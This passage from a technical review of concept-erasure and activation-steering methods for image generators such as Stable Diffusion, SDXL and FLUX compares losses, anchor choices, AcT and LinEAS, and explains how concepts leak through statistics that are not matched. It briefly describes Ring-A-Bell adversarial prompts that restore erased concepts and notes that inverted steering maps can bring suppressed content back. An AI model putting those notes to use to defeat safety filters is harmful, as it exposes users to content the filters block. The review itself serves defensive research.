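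These losses differ in how strongly each training picture changes the model's weights. Compared with the plain squared difference, the Hellinger loss multiplies a picture's gradient by exp(−m) and the χ² loss multiplies it by exp(m). Pictures on which the model is still farthest from the anchor therefore have less influence under Hellinger and more under χ². The table lists these factors and the nudity rates that Novello and colleagues measured on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The standard test prompts often lead to unsafe pictures, and the Ring-A-Bell prompts come from an attack designed to bring back an erased concept.

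| Loss | Gradient factor at m = 0.1 | Gradient factor at m = 2 | Nudity, standard prompts | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared difference (concept ablation) | 1 | 1 | 12.0% | 6.3% |
| Hellinger | 0.90 | 0.14 | 6.3% | 15.7% |
| χ² | 1.11 | 7.39 | 20.4% | 25.3% |

Novello and colleagues recommend χ² for stronger erasure, but in these tests it leaked most on both prompt sets. Hellinger halved the leakage rate on standard prompts but more than doubled it on Ring-A-Bell. It leaked less than concept ablation on another set of adversarial prompts (4.9% against 11.8%).

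Novello and colleagues measured leakage for Grumpy Cat with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. After training with the Hellinger loss, CLIP matched 70% of the pictures to "Grumpy Cat" rather than to the anchor, compared with 53% for the squared difference. But Hellinger preserved other characters much better, with Snoopy at 97%, compared with 70% for the squared difference. The paper says Hellinger "consistently dominates" the squared difference, but this result looks more like better preservation in exchange for more leakage, which is what smaller gradients would produce.

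If a divergence has no simple formula, a second network must estimate it during training, and the two networks are trained against each other. When Novello and colleagues estimated KL this way to suppress Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 2.1, CLIP still detected the style in every picture, compared with 20% after concept ablation. They attribute the erratic behaviour of such losses to noisy estimates from small batches.

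### Reweighting the original distribution

George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, object that most erasure methods start from an update rule and never specify the distribution that should result. TILDE starts from the distribution. Let E(x) measure the evidence that picture x shows the suppressed concept. Among all models whose average evidence stays below a chosen limit, TILDE aims for the one with the smallest KL(new‖old), averaged over prompts. A Lagrange multiplier λ for the limit turns this into minimising the average of log(p_new/p_old) + λE, and the solution for a prompt y is

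p_new(x|y) = p_old(x|y)·exp(−λE(x))/Z(y)

where Z(y) makes the probabilities add up to 1. No anchor appears in this formula. Since the new distribution comes first in the divergence, it can't include pictures that the original model would never make for that prompt. Pictures without evidence keep their relative frequencies.

Suppressing a concept this way can leave some of it behind. If 90% of the pictures for a prompt show the concept, and the evidence is 1 when it is present and 0 otherwise, then λ = 5 reduces the concept's weight to 0.9 × e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0061. The remaining pictures keep their weight of 0.1. The concept's new share is 0.0061/0.1061, or about 5.7%, so even a model that matched this distribution perfectly would leak.

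The leakage also depends on the prompt. If the original model draws the concept 99.9% of the time, as it might when the prompt simply names it, the same λ leaves it in 87% of pictures. Reducing this to 5.7% would take a λ of about 9.7. The pictures without the concept would then be like the one in a thousand where the original model failed to follow the prompt.

George and colleagues compute the evidence from the CLIP similarity between the picture and a few short descriptions of the concept. The evidence is zero below a threshold and grows exponentially above it. Without the threshold, the method suppressed Pikachu completely, but the model then drew related concepts correctly only 8% of the time, compared with 76% at the chosen threshold.

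TILDE gives each noisy picture a continuation weight, which is high when denoising from there tends to end in pictures with little evidence of the concept. The new probability of each denoising step divided by the old one must equal the weight after the step divided by the weight before it. When these ratios are multiplied along a path, the intermediate weights cancel, leaving exp(−λE) for the final picture, times a constant. Because the weights are unknown, a second network learns their gradient, and training matches this gradient to the change in the model's score.

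George and colleagues tested the result with a vision-language model that answers yes-or-no questions about pictures. This check is useful because training against CLIP might lower the CLIP score without removing the concept. The unmodified model drew what the prompt asked for 89% of the time.

| | Objects | Characters | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent, TILDE | 97% | 99% | 88% |
| Concept absent, concept ablation | 61% | 97% | 86% |
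| Related concepts drawn correctly, TILDE | 72% | 64% | 76% |
| Related concepts drawn correctly, concept ablation | 91% | 59% | 72% |

For characters and styles, TILDE was slightly better at both suppressing the concept and preserving its neighbours. For objects, it suppressed far more but also damaged more neighbours, which George and colleagues attribute to objects being more closely tied to similar ones. Part of the benefit comes from matching a whole distribution. When they trained the model only to minimise evidence of Pikachu, it suppressed the character just as well, but accuracy on unrelated prompts fell to 33%, compared with 88% for TILDE.

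### Choosing the anchor

Methods that need an anchor usually leave the choice to the user. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) pairs celebrities with "person", R2D2 with "robot", and nudity with "dressed person". *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026), a method for flow-matching models, uses the broader category as the anchor or, if there isn't a clear one, a distinctly different concept of the same kind.

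Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested how the choice of replacement affects other concepts. They erased 25 concepts one at a time, drawn from five groups such as dogs and vehicles. After each erasure, they used an image classifier to check which of the concepts the model could still draw. When the replacement was the empty prompt, erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, removed it completely and made the model much worse at drawing the other dogs. Most unrelated concepts hardly changed. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote, a small bell tower, which even the original model drew correctly only about 60% of the time.

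They then compared seven anchors for the same concept. A synonym did the least damage but also suppressed the concept least. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. In all five groups, the best preservation came from a close relative that was not a synonym, such as the Clumber spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck. These close relatives did better than broader categories such as "dog".

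Sun and colleagues also varied the anchor while keeping the method fixed, and found smaller effects. Over five kinds of object, the suppressed object remained recognisable in 7.4% of pictures with the empty prompt as anchor, 6.2% with a random concept and 4.6% with a related one. When they erased 100 celebrities at once, other celebrities remained recognisable in 91.6% of pictures with the empty prompt, 94.4% with "celebrity" and 94.7% with "car". The unrelated anchor "car" thus did about as well as "celebrity", but the method had an explicit list of those other celebrities to preserve, so the choice of anchor probably mattered less.

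Several methods search for an anchor automatically. Bui and colleagues alternate between training the model and looking for the anchor that makes the loss largest. One term of the loss is large when the anchor's output differs from the suppressed concept's, which rules out synonyms. Another is large when the weight changes alter the model's output for the anchor, which favours closely related concepts. The anchor can be a mixture of several words. In a test that erased five kinds of object and kept five others, a classifier listed the right object among its top five guesses for 95.6% of pictures of the kept objects, against 66.5% for concept ablation and 97.6% for the original model. Bui and colleagues' method and concept ablation suppressed the erased objects about equally well, at 95.7% and 96.8%.

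Zhao and colleagues adjust the suppressed concept's own embedding until the cosine similarity between two noise predictions reaches zero. One version compares the predictions directly, and the other compares each one's difference from the prediction for an empty prompt. The table gives their averages over nine artistic styles. The last column uses LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, to compare pictures in the other styles before and after erasure.

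| Anchor | Suppressed style recognised | Other styles recognised | Visible change in other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 14.2% | 93.6% | 0.185 |
| Broader category (concept ablation) | 20.9% | 94.2% | 0.128 |
| AdvAnchor, direct comparison | 4.2% | 94.1% | 0.177 |
| AdvAnchor, comparison relative to the empty prompt | 10.2% | 95.8% | 0.118 |

Using the broader category or the empty prompt as the replacement gave nearly the same recognition rates for the other styles, but the pictures changed less with the broader category. A classifier alone would have missed most of that difference. Some of the difference may come from other features of the methods, since the empty-prompt results come from a separate method, SDD.

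AutoAnchor builds its anchor from likely substitutes for the suppressed concept. A language model writes sentences about the concept and fills in other words in its place. The program discards near-synonyms, averages the embeddings of the rest, and adjusts the average until it produces cross-attention patterns like those of the suppressed concept. Wen and colleagues justify this method with a proof that hand-picked anchors push the model away from the region of realistic pictures. However, they assume that a poorly chosen anchor changes the model's predictions in an effectively random direction. In a space with many dimensions, nearly every random direction leads away from that region, so their conclusion follows mostly from this assumption.

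In their experiments, they kept concept ablation's training and changed only its anchor for Van Gogh. The CLIP score between the pictures and the suppressed prompt, where lower means better suppression, was 30.85 with the hand-picked anchor, 31.29 with the plain average and 25.02 after the adjustment. Most of the improvement in suppression therefore came from matching the attention patterns. The score for other concepts, where higher is better, rose from 32.69 to 34.98. The gains were smaller for nudity, where the suppressed concept's score fell only from 33.34 to 32.06.

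*GRACE* (2026) derives a separate anchor from each training prompt by simple geometry. With the embeddings e_c of the prompt and e_s of the suppressed concept both scaled to length 1, it computes

e_c − (e_cᵀe_s)e_s

and rescales the result to length 1. This removes the part of the prompt that points in the concept's direction and keeps the rest, so a prompt about a nude figure on a beach should still lead to a beach. It removes only one direction, though, and any trace of the concept in other directions stays in the anchor.

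A close anchor may make the model more likely to recover the concept during later fine-tuning, which none of these preservation scores measure. Novello and colleagues cite earlier work that found this effect. In that work, distant anchors made recovery less likely, but the resulting images had little to do with the prompt.

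## Moving internal activations towards those of prompts without the concept

Activation Transport (AcT) suppresses a concept by applying transport maps to the network's activations during image generation, so the model needs no further training. Rodríguez and colleagues at Apple fit a separate one-dimensional map for each activation. To suppress a pink elephant, for example, the map makes the activation's values on prompts with a pink elephant resemble its values on prompts without one. Each map is a linear approximation to matching the two sets of values by rank.

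### From prompts to maps

AcT starts with two sets of prompts that differ mainly in the suppressed concept. Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of "a house and a tree with a pink elephant next to it" and "a house and a tree". AcT runs the model on both sets and records the activations in the chosen layers. Each activation has a value at every position in the picture, or at every token in a text, and AcT averages these values to get one number per activation and prompt. The averages from prompts with the concept are the source values, and those from prompts without it are the target values.

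When Rodríguez and colleagues used AcT to make the language model Gemma2-2B less toxic, averaging values across tokens harmed the model less than the alternatives did. With averaging, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 53.1 to 51.9. Keeping only the last token's value reduced toxicity slightly more but lowered the score to 48.5.

For a single activation, the optimal transport map is the rank-matching formula G⁻¹(F(u)). A generator can have millions of activations, and storing two cumulative distributions for each would be impractical. Linear-AcT, the version that Rodríguez and colleagues tested, replaces each map with a straight line that takes only two numbers:

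T(a) = ωa + β

To find the slope ω and the offset β, the program sorts both sets of values, so that a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ and b₁ ≤ … ≤ bₙ, and pairs the values with the same rank. It then minimises

Σᵢ(bᵢ − ωaᵢ − β)²

The derivative with respect to β is zero when β = m_b − ωm_a, where m_a and m_b are the two means. Substituting this, and writing ãᵢ = aᵢ − m_a and b̃ᵢ = bᵢ − m_b, leaves Σᵢ(b̃ᵢ − ωãᵢ)². The derivative of this sum with respect to ω is −2Σᵢãᵢ(b̃ᵢ − ωãᵢ), which is zero when

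ω = Σᵢãᵢb̃ᵢ / Σᵢãᵢ²

In the earlier four-number example, the source was {2, 4, 6, 8} and the target was {1, 1.5, 2, 2.5}. After centring, the source values are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the target values are −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. The products of the matched centred values add up to 5 and the squares of the centred source values add up to 20, so the slope is 5/20 = 0.25 and the offset is 1.75 − 0.25 × 5 = 0.5. This line passes through all four rank-matched pairs.

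The November 2024 version of the paper misprints this formula, putting the squared target values in the denominator. These squares add up to 1.25, which would give a slope of 4 and spread the four results from −10.25 to 13.75. The final conference version has the correct formula.

When the sorted pairs do not lie on a line, the fitted slope is the ratio of the standard deviations, σ_b/σ_a, multiplied by the correlation between the sorted values. That correlation is at most 1, so Linear-AcT tends to leave the results too close together. With the target {1.19, 1.19, 2.31, 2.31}, the slope is 0.224, and the results have a standard deviation of 0.50 instead of the target's 0.56. Reinhard's transfer would match the standard deviation, but neither method reproduces the target's two clusters. Rodríguez and colleagues found that most activations in current models have a single peak, which makes a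 line a reasonable choice. Even a perfect fit would match only the marginals, because each activation has its own map.

### One layer at a time

A map in one layer changes the input to the next layer. AcT therefore fits the first layer's maps, reruns the prompts with those maps in place, fits the second layer's maps to the new activations, and continues this way through the network.

Fitting the layers in sequence was only slightly better than fitting them all at once in the published tests, which used language models. On Gemma2-2B, Rodríguez and colleagues found toxic text in 0.56% of outputs with the first method and 0.65% with the second. Results varied by about 0.2 percentage points between runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

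By the paper's definition, the prompts without the concept also pass through the maps in earlier layers, as they will when the model runs, since the maps act on every prompt. The target values can therefore drift from those of the original network. In the four-number example, the line 0.25a + 0.5 would change the target's own values to 0.75, 0.875, 1 and 1.125. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) object in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* that applying such maps to every input can harm unrelated outputs.

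### Mean shifts as a special case

Many earlier methods for steering activations add the same amount to every value. Rodríguez and colleagues show that this is what a transport map does when the source and target are normal distributions with equal variance. The ratio of standard deviations is then 1, so the map becomes

T(a) = a + m_b − m_a

They call it Mean-AcT. Equal variance is not enough if the two distributions have different shapes, because a shift can't change a shape.

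Earlier methods differ mainly in how they choose the shift. ActAdd takes the difference between the activations of two contrasting prompts, and CAA averages the difference over many prompts. ITI-C trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets and shifts activations perpendicular to its boundary. In the four-number example, subtracting the difference in means put every result outside the target's range. A network may respond unpredictably to values that did not occur in training, which is the main argument for correcting the spread as well as the mean.

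The evidence for this correction varies by task. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the standard deviations of activations for toxic and harmless text differ in Gemma2-2B, but Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT reduced toxicity almost equally, to 0.54% and 0.56% of outputs. The slope mattered more when they tried to introduce a topic such as football into the text. Linear-AcT worked best at a strength of about 1, where the map should match the target, while Mean-AcT needed about 2.5.

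A shift fitted to averages over a picture can also leave most of a concept's activation in place and disturb the background. Suppose an activation is 10 on the tenth of the picture that an elephant occupies and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 1 with the elephant and 0 without it, so the mean shift subtracts 1 everywhere. The activation falls to 9 on the elephant and to −1 on the background. A linear function with a slope other than 1 could correct this better, but averaging discards the elephant's location.

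### Strength and transport support

AcT has a strength setting λ between 0 and 1:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

When λ is 0, the activation doesn't change, and when λ is 1, it moves the full distance to the target. With λ = 0.5, the four source values become 1.5, 2.75, 4 and 5.25. Each value moves half its full distance, so the resulting distribution lies between the source and the target.

Methods that add a shift usually multiply it by a strength with no upper limit, and users have to search for the best value. For ITI-C, the best strength was 8 for toxicity in Gemma2-2B, 3 for toxicity in Llama3-8B, and 2 for adding a style in SDXL. AcT did best at 1 in all three cases. This consistency is a practical advantage because a search requires test prompts and a reliable way to score the results.

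A map fitted to a few hundred prompts is least reliable at the extremes, where there are few values to fit. When suppressing a concept, AcT therefore changes an activation only if its value lies between the smallest and largest source values in the sample, a range Rodríguez and colleagues call the transport support. In the four-number example, this range is 2 to 8, so a value of 10 would not change.

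The rule creates jumps at the ends of the range. For example, a value of 2 becomes 1 while 1.9 stays the same, which reverses their order. A prompt in which the concept is unusually prominent could also push an activation beyond the sampled range, and the map would then leave it unchanged.

To choose the range, Rodríguez and colleagues tried nine settings on Gemma2-2B, from the middle fifth of the source values to no limit. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises when a language model predicts ordinary text less well. The full sampled range gave the lowest toxicity among the settings that raised perplexity by less than one point. Removing the limit raised perplexity further. They set no limit when adding a concept or style.

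Without the support rule, and with λ fixed, the two numbers of each map can be merged into a neighbouring linear layer, so generation takes no extra time. AcT then changes the model's weights, which makes it a form of concept erasure. The jumps introduced by the support rule prevent this merging, so the maps have to remain a separate step when the rule is used.

### The pink elephant experiment

Rodríguez and colleagues tested suppression on a four-step version of SDXL and on FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1. In SDXL they placed maps after all the normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard range. In FLUX they changed the output of most blocks but left out those nearest the end because changing them damaged the pictures.

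The suppressed concepts were a pink elephant, a white bear and a gorilla. The team fitted the maps using 2,048 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. The plain captions were the target prompts, and the same captions with added phrases such as "with a pink elephant in plain view" were the source prompts.

The test used 512 other captions with added negations, such as "without a pink elephant". Since the maps came from prompts for images with an elephant, this is a fair test of whether they carry over to negation. It doesn't show how well the maps would suppress an elephant that the user requests.

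The team used CLIP to test whether each picture matched "A picture of a pink elephant" better than "A picture of something", with the same wording for the other two concepts. They also measured CLIPScore, the similarity between the picture and the plain caption, to check whether the rest of the scene was preserved.

Rodríguez and colleagues plotted both measures against strengths from 0.1 to 10. AcT suppressed the concepts most at a strength of 1, and kept a higher CLIPScore than ITI-C for a similar reduction. ITI-C needed a strength of 4 on SDXL and 5 on FLUX. A shaded zone in the plots marks where pictures have lost their content. They conclude that ITI-C suppresses the concepts only by damaging the rest of the picture.

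The sample pictures support this for SDXL, but less clearly for FLUX. The table summarises how Rodríguez and colleagues describe the pictures made with each method at its best strength. Each row covers two captions and all three concepts.

| Model | Captions | Linear-AcT | ITI-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | parked cars; cat at a monitor | removed all three | failed on the gorilla, blurred the picture for the elephant |
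| SDXL | banana and cheese; tiered cake | removed all three | tended to change the rest of the picture |
| SDXL | vase; bananas and a coin | removed all three, sometimes changed the rest | changed the rest for all three |
| FLUX | tiered cake; bananas and a coin | left the white bear with the cake | removed all three |
| FLUX | banana and cheese; sandwich | left the white bear, and the gorilla with the sandwich | removed all three |

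On FLUX, Linear-AcT also changed other parts of the picture at high strength, as ITI-C did. The team chose these samples as illustrations, some specifically as failures, so they can't be used to estimate a leakage rate. They show that AcT's advantage on SDXL did not fully carry over to FLUX. Mean-AcT succeeded on the same SDXL samples as Linear-AcT, so these pictures are not evidence that correcting the spread helped.

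Negative prompts were not an easy substitute. In the published samples, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 still drew the unwanted animals when the negative prompt named them. But the main prompt also named the animals, with the phrase "cannot be seen anywhere", so the two prompts worked against each other.

CLIP measures suppression imperfectly. It summarises the whole picture in one vector, so a small gorilla in the background may hardly affect the result. A remnant such as a grey elephant or a pink trunk could count as either a success or a failure. A picture of pure noise may fit "A picture of something" better than "A picture of a gorilla", and would then count as a success. CLIPScore helps detect that case, but it measures only similarity to the caption, so if the caption mentions a cat and a monitor, a change in the room around them might go unnoticed.

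### Training all the maps together

AcT fits each layer's map to that layer's own source and target values, ignoring how errors there affect later layers. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, argue that this makes the maps less reliable on new prompts. Their method, LinEAS, uses the same kind of straight-line map but trains all layers' maps together.

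The training loss is the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance between the moved source values and the target values, computed separately for each activation and summed over all activations in the chosen layers. In the four-number example, the distance starts at 13.375 and falls to zero when the map reaches 0.25a + 0.5. Because the loss covers all these layers, training can adjust an early map to reduce a mismatch in a later layer. The target values come from the network with no maps in place, so they do not drift as they can in AcT.

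The loss resembles the sliced Wasserstein distance, but it uses only the original axes instead of averaging over all directions. It would be zero for the earlier two-pixel example, where the pictures differed even though each channel matched. Maiorca (2026), one of the developers of LinEAS, gives a practical reason for this choice in the doctoral thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*. A layer has far more activations than there are sample prompts, which makes relations between activations hard to estimate. The simpler loss also worked better in practice than the Sinkhorn divergence, which takes these relations into account.

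An optional penalty limits how many activations LinEAS changes. The penalty grows as each map's slope moves away from 1 and its offset moves away from 0, the values at which the map leaves an activation unchanged. After every training step, the program moves the slopes and offsets towards these values, and sets any that are close enough to exactly 1 or 0 respectively. A second part of the penalty treats each layer's maps as a group, so it can switch off all the maps in a layer.

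When Maiorca's team used LinEAS to reduce toxicity in the language model Qwen2.5-7B, changing about 1% of the activations worked about as well as changing all of them and preserved more of the model's general ability. The image tests did not use the penalty, so they don't show whether changing so few activations would be enough to suppress a visual concept.

Joint training takes longer. With 32 sentences on each side, fitting the maps for Qwen2.5-7B took 500 seconds with LinEAS, which trains them jointly, and 30 seconds with Linear-AcT on the same GPU.

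### Removing concepts with 32 prompts

Maiorca compares LinEAS with Linear-AcT and ITI-C on DMD2, a version of SDXL that generates a picture in a single step. The 15 suppressed concepts were five styles, such as ukiyo-e; five objects, such as a car or an axolotl; and five kinds of view, such as fisheye. The team used 32 source prompts and 32 target prompts for each concept. They used CLIP to measure how closely the result matched a description of the concept, and the image-recognition model DINOv2 to measure how closely it resembled the unmodified model's picture.

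| Method | Preferred by users | Similarity to the original picture | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI-C | 12.4% | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Linear-AcT | 24.4% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| LinEAS | 63.3% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

Lower similarity to the concept means better suppression, and the three methods were nearly equal on this measure. The advantage of LinEAS was that it changed the rest of the picture less. The user study also mainly measured preservation. Ten people made 1,000 choices in all, each time picking the picture that best combined "prompt and style" while staying faithful to the original. They were not asked whether the suppressed concept had gone, so the 63.3% result is good evidence that LinEAS preserves the picture better but only weak evidence that it suppresses the concept better.

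Similarity to the original is also a poor measure when read alone, since a method that changes nothing would score 1. A separate comparison of layers in DMD2 shows the trade-off:

| Where LinEAS acted | Similarity to the original picture | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| All normalisation layers | 0.714 | 0.131 |
| Attention values | 0.818 | 0.140 |
| Attention keys and queries | 0.935 | 0.157 |

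The settings that changed the pictures least also left the most of the concept in place. Maiorca describes the first row as the setting from the main comparison, but the scores in that comparison were 0.66 and 0.18. It is therefore safer to compare results within each table than between the two.

The training settings may explain part of the preservation. The team trained for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 with AdamW, an optimiser that typically changes each parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so a slope or offset could move by only about 0.1 in total. If the maps initially left activations unchanged, they would still have altered them only slightly after training, although small changes in 256 layers can add up.

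Each training step also used batches of only four prompts, which biases the loss. Suppose the source and target both follow a standard normal distribution, so the correct slope is 1. Four random draws, once sorted, have average values of −1.03, −0.30, 0.30 and 1.03. The squares of these averages sum to 2.30, while the expected sum of the squared draws is 4. For independent batches of four, the slope that minimises the expected loss is the ratio of these two sums, 0.57. Training on such small batches therefore pulls the activations closer together than the target activations are, even when there is nothing to correct. The low learning rate would have limited this effect.

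Most of the evidence for AcT and LinEAS comes from their developers. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues later tested LinEAS, but two of its developers were on their team. Linear-AcT also outperforms ITI-C less consistently than the first tests suggested. In Maiorca's toxicity experiments, ITI-C produced slightly less toxic text than Linear-AcT in two of the three language models. Those experiments used only 32 sentences on each side, whereas the maps in the original experiments came from hundreds.

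Maiorca's team inverted the LinEAS maps with the formula (x − β)/ω, which works whenever the slope ω is not zero, and found that the inverted maps tended to add the concept to pictures instead of removing it. The original maps move the concept's activations to values that make later layers produce something else, but they erase no information because each map is reversible. Anyone who has the maps can therefore use them to bring out the concept they were meant to suppress.

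## Leakage through statistics that are not matched

Every distribution-matching method compares the source with the target through some statistic, such as a mean, a covariance or a set of histograms. Once the two distributions agree on that statistic, the method makes no further corrections, even if they still differ in other ways. If the concept to be suppressed depends on one of those other differences, it will stay in the images. Researchers encountered this problem in texture synthesis before anyone tried to suppress concepts in image generators.

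### Gram matrices and unstable textures

Texture synthesis makes a new picture that looks like more of the same material as a sample, for instance a larger area of the same gravel. The method that Gatys and colleagues published in 2015 runs both pictures through VGG-19, a network for recognising objects. Each layer computes many features, and each feature has an activation at every position in the picture. The program starts from noise and adjusts the new picture until its Gram matrices match the sample's in several layers. If Fᵢ(p) is the activation of feature i at position p, the Gram matrix has the entries

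Gᵢⱼ = average over p of Fᵢ(p)Fⱼ(p)

The entry for a feature with itself is its average square, μ² + σ², where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Risser, Wilmot and Barnes (2017), in *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses*, point out that this sum determines neither μ nor σ. For example, a feature with mean 0.707 and no spread has an average square of 0.5, and so does a feature with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. If the feature were brightness, the first case would be an evenly grey picture and the second a picture that is half black and half white.

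Risser and colleagues trace two kinds of artefact to this ambiguity. Brightness and contrast drift across the texture, and the drift gets worse as the new picture gets larger. Sharp changes of colour also blur into gradual ones, an effect they call ghosting.

With many features, the Gram matrix also records how each pair of features varies together, but this does not remove the ambiguity. For m features, a linear change of the activations has m(m+1) adjustable numbers, while keeping the Gram matrix fixed and giving every feature a new variance imposes only m(m+3)/2 conditions. For 64 features, that is 4,160 numbers and 2,144 conditions. Risser and colleagues tested large numbers of random cases with up to 64 features and found a solution every time. This shows that such activations exist, but not that a real picture could produce each of them.

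Their remedy adds a histogram loss for each feature. At every step, the program matches the new picture's activations to the sample's by rank, then moves the activations towards the matched values. This steadied the brightness and reduced the ghosting. They used about 700 steps per picture, whereas textures made with Gram matrices alone were sometimes still unstable after 1,000.

Histogram losses without Gram matrices kept the brightness steady but broke some small structures, probably because separate histograms don't record which features occur together. Using histogram losses and Gram matrices together worked best. With a histogram loss only in a deep layer, the brightness was stable, but the texture contained smooth colour gradients that the sample did not have, because each activation in a deep layer covers a large area that overlaps its neighbours' areas, so features blend. Adding a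 histogram loss in the first layer reduced these gradients.

The evidence for these repairs consists of sample pictures. Luan, Paris and colleagues (2018) give a similar example in *Deep Painterly Harmonization*, which describes a method for pasting photographed objects into paintings. When they removed the histogram loss, the pasted object lost the painting's dot texture in some places. They also attribute this to the Gram matrices.

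### Features that differ only in combination

Activation methods such as Linear-AcT match each activation's distribution separately, so they can miss a concept that changes only how activations combine. Suppose two features are always equal when the concept is present and always opposite when it is absent:

| Concept | First feature | Second feature | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
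| Present | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Absent | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Absent | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

If the two rows in each pair are equally likely, each feature is 1 half the time and −1 half the time, whether or not the concept is present. Rank matching therefore leaves every value unchanged. Linear-AcT fits a slope of 1 and an offset of 0, Mean-AcT adds nothing, and the LinEAS loss for this layer is already zero. Any later part of the network that adds the two features can still detect the concept.

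Rotating the axes by 45 degrees exposes the difference, as it does for the two-pixel pictures in colour transfer. The sum is 2 or −2 with the concept and 0 without it. Iterative distribution transfer rotates its axes for this reason.

Reversing the sign of the second feature would also remove the concept, and mapping each feature separately could achieve this. But the histograms provide no basis for choosing this map over leaving the feature unchanged, and rank matching never reverses the order of values.

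Linear-AcT can also miss a change in correlation when the marginals differ. It pairs values by rank, so its slopes are never negative, and multiplying two activations by positive numbers and adding constants does not change their correlation. If a concept raises that correlation from 0.1 to 0.8, Linear-AcT can correct both means and both spreads and still leave the correlation at 0.8. Within the layer, the correlation can change only because Linear-AcT does not move values outside the transport support.

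Matching the covariance would reveal the difference in the table, but it can miss differences that involve three features at once. Take three features that are each 0 or 1. With the concept, they are equally likely to be (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) or (0,0,1). Without it, they are equally likely to be (0,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,0,1) or (0,1,1). In both cases, each feature is 1 half the time, and any two features are both 1 a quarter of the time. The histograms and Gram matrices are therefore the same in both cases, even though the features add up to 3, 1, 1 and 1 with the concept and 0, 2, 2 and 2 without it.

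Adding the three features amounts to projecting them onto a diagonal axis. *A Sliced Wasserstein Loss for Neural Texture Synthesis* (Heitz, Vanhoey and colleagues, 2020) replaces both the Gram matrices and the histogram losses with the sliced Wasserstein distance, using as many random axes as the layer has features. In the paper's tests, reducing this distance also reduced the mismatch between Gram matrices, but reducing that mismatch did not reduce the distance. The new loss took 1.7 to 2.8 times as much computing.

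Even matching the distribution of features completely does not constrain where they appear in the image. Heitz and colleagues show that their loss cannot reproduce a checkerboard, because moving the squares around doesn't change the distribution of features. They fix this by giving each position an extra number that marks which kind of square it belongs to.

A better statistic would help an activation method only if the method's maps could correct the mismatches that the statistic reveals. Heitz and colleagues' program has great freedom to correct a mismatch because it can change every pixel. In the two-feature table, a sliced distance would reveal the concept, but a separate line with a positive slope for each feature could only shrink or shift the values, so it could never make equal features opposite.

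### Tests on synthetic shapes

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple maps could handle such shapes, but not whether real activations have them. They used two clouds of points in two dimensions, one standing for activations from unsafe prompts and the other for activations from safe prompts. They compared a mean shift and Linear-AcT with a small neural network, the kind of map used in their own method, Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT).

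| Unsafe points | Safe points | Result with Linear-AcT | Result with the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round cloud | Same shape elsewhere | match | match |
| Horizontal oval | Vertical oval with the same centre | thin vertical strip | match |
| Crescent | Compact round cloud | smaller crescent in the right area | match |
| Four clusters | Two clusters farther in, two farther out | scattered clusters | each cluster at its own destination |

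The four clusters are a clear case of a joint difference. They lie at the corners of a square, and those on one diagonal have to move inwards while those on the other move outwards. A map that uses only the horizontal position cannot move all the points on the right correctly, because those at the top and those at the bottom belong to different diagonals. The crescent is a different problem, since no linear map can straighten its bend.

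The result for the ovals is less convincing. Chrabąszcz and colleagues attribute the failure to Linear-AcT's inability to rotate, but this case does not need rotation. If the horizontal oval has a standard deviation of 2 across and 1 upwards, slopes of 0.5 across and 2 upwards turn it into a vertical oval with the right proportions. Something else must explain the thin strip, perhaps how they fitted the map. Tilted ovals would have been a better test. Two ovals of the same size, one leaning 45 degrees to the left and the other 45 degrees to the right, have identical marginals, so Linear-AcT would change nothing.

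The neural network may also have had an advantage apart from its flexibility, because CAT's training loss pairs each unsafe example with a particular safe one, whereas Linear-AcT receives two unpaired sets. The network may have learned from the pairs where each cluster should go. Chrabąszcz and colleagues present the results as scatter plots without scores, so the size of the errors is unclear. The tests establish that separate linear maps fail on some shapes, but the researchers drew those shapes themselves, so the tests don't show whether real activations form similar ones.

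### Curved concepts in FLUX.1

Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from a real image generator in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They examined ten concepts with a natural order, such as a person's age or the curliness of hair, and chose five stages for each. For hair, these were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily. They generated all five stages from the same starting noise, changing only the words for the stage, and repeated this with many noise samples.

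Butt and colleagues ran FLUX.1-schnell for a single denoising step and recorded what one block of the network added to the activations at each position in the picture. They chose this block because, when they removed its contribution, the pictures no longer followed the prompted stage.

They then used 700 noise samples to draw a straight line from the average activations for the first stage to those for the last, and tested it on the remaining samples. For each stage in between, they measured how much of its displacement from the first stage was perpendicular to the line. A score of 0 means the stage lies on the line, and a score of 1 means the displacement is at right angles to it. They corrected for noise in the averages, so a concept that followed a straight line should score close to 0. Every intermediate stage scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7, which corresponds to an angle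 of about 44 degrees from the line.

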